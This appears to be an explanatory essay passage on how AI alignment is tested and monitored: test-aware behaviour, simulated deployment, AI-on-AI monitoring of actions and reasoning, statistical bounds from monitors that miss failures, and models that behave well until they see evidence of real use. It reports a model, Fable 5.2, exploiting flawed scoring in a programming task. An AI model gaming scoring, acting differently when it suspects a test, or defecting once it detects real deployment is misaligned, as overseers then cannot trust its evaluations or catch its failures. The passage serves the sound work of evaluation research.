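A model that suspects a constructed scenario is a test may behave better or worse, and this affects which failures a search finds. If the model behaves better, the search will tend to move towards scenarios that look real, because those are the ones in which the model fails. This should make the search harder but its results more trustworthy. If the model behaves worse in scenarios that look artificial, the search will move towards those and may return failures that would never happen in real use. Testers can easily check which is happening by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, as peralice did.

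Traps are probably the easiest scenarios for a model to recognise. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task whose scoring had accidental flaws, and the model exploited them. peralice suspects that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as another recent Claude model, and has mainly become better at avoiding deliberate traps. This is a single task, but it suggests that a low failure rate on constructed traps is weak evidence that a model will rarely exploit accidental flaws.

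Prompts sampled from real use contain fewer signs of a test than constructed ones, but replaying them can add some. Replaying a prompt is simple for a chat model, but for an agent the tester also has to imitate the files, websites and people the agent would have dealt with, and any mistake can reveal the test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring during training and real use, and adversarial audits. Using them together at least lets the developer compare results from methods with different weaknesses.

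Monitoring real use avoids the problem of artificial prompts, but the failures then have real consequences, and someone has to notice them. Usually, one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

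A clean record is weaker evidence if the monitor misses some failures. After n conversations without an alarm, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of 3/n if the monitor catches every failure, but 3/(nd) if it catches only a share d of them. For three million conversations, the limit is 1 in a million if the monitor catches every failure and 1 in 100,000 if it catches one in ten.

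The hardest case is a model that behaves well until its prompt contains reliable evidence of real use. Wu and Hilton suggest testing for this with a distribution of prompts so broad that every prompt the model could receive in real use has at least a tiny probability. The tester would then estimate the chance of a catastrophic output, defining "catastrophic" so strictly that the model couldn't produce such an output by accident. If a tester can't fake the evidence, as with a valid digital signature, no search will construct the failing prompt. Extrapolating from activations might still detect the danger, but in Wu and Hilton's experiments it was less accurate than searching, even on models with at most four layers.
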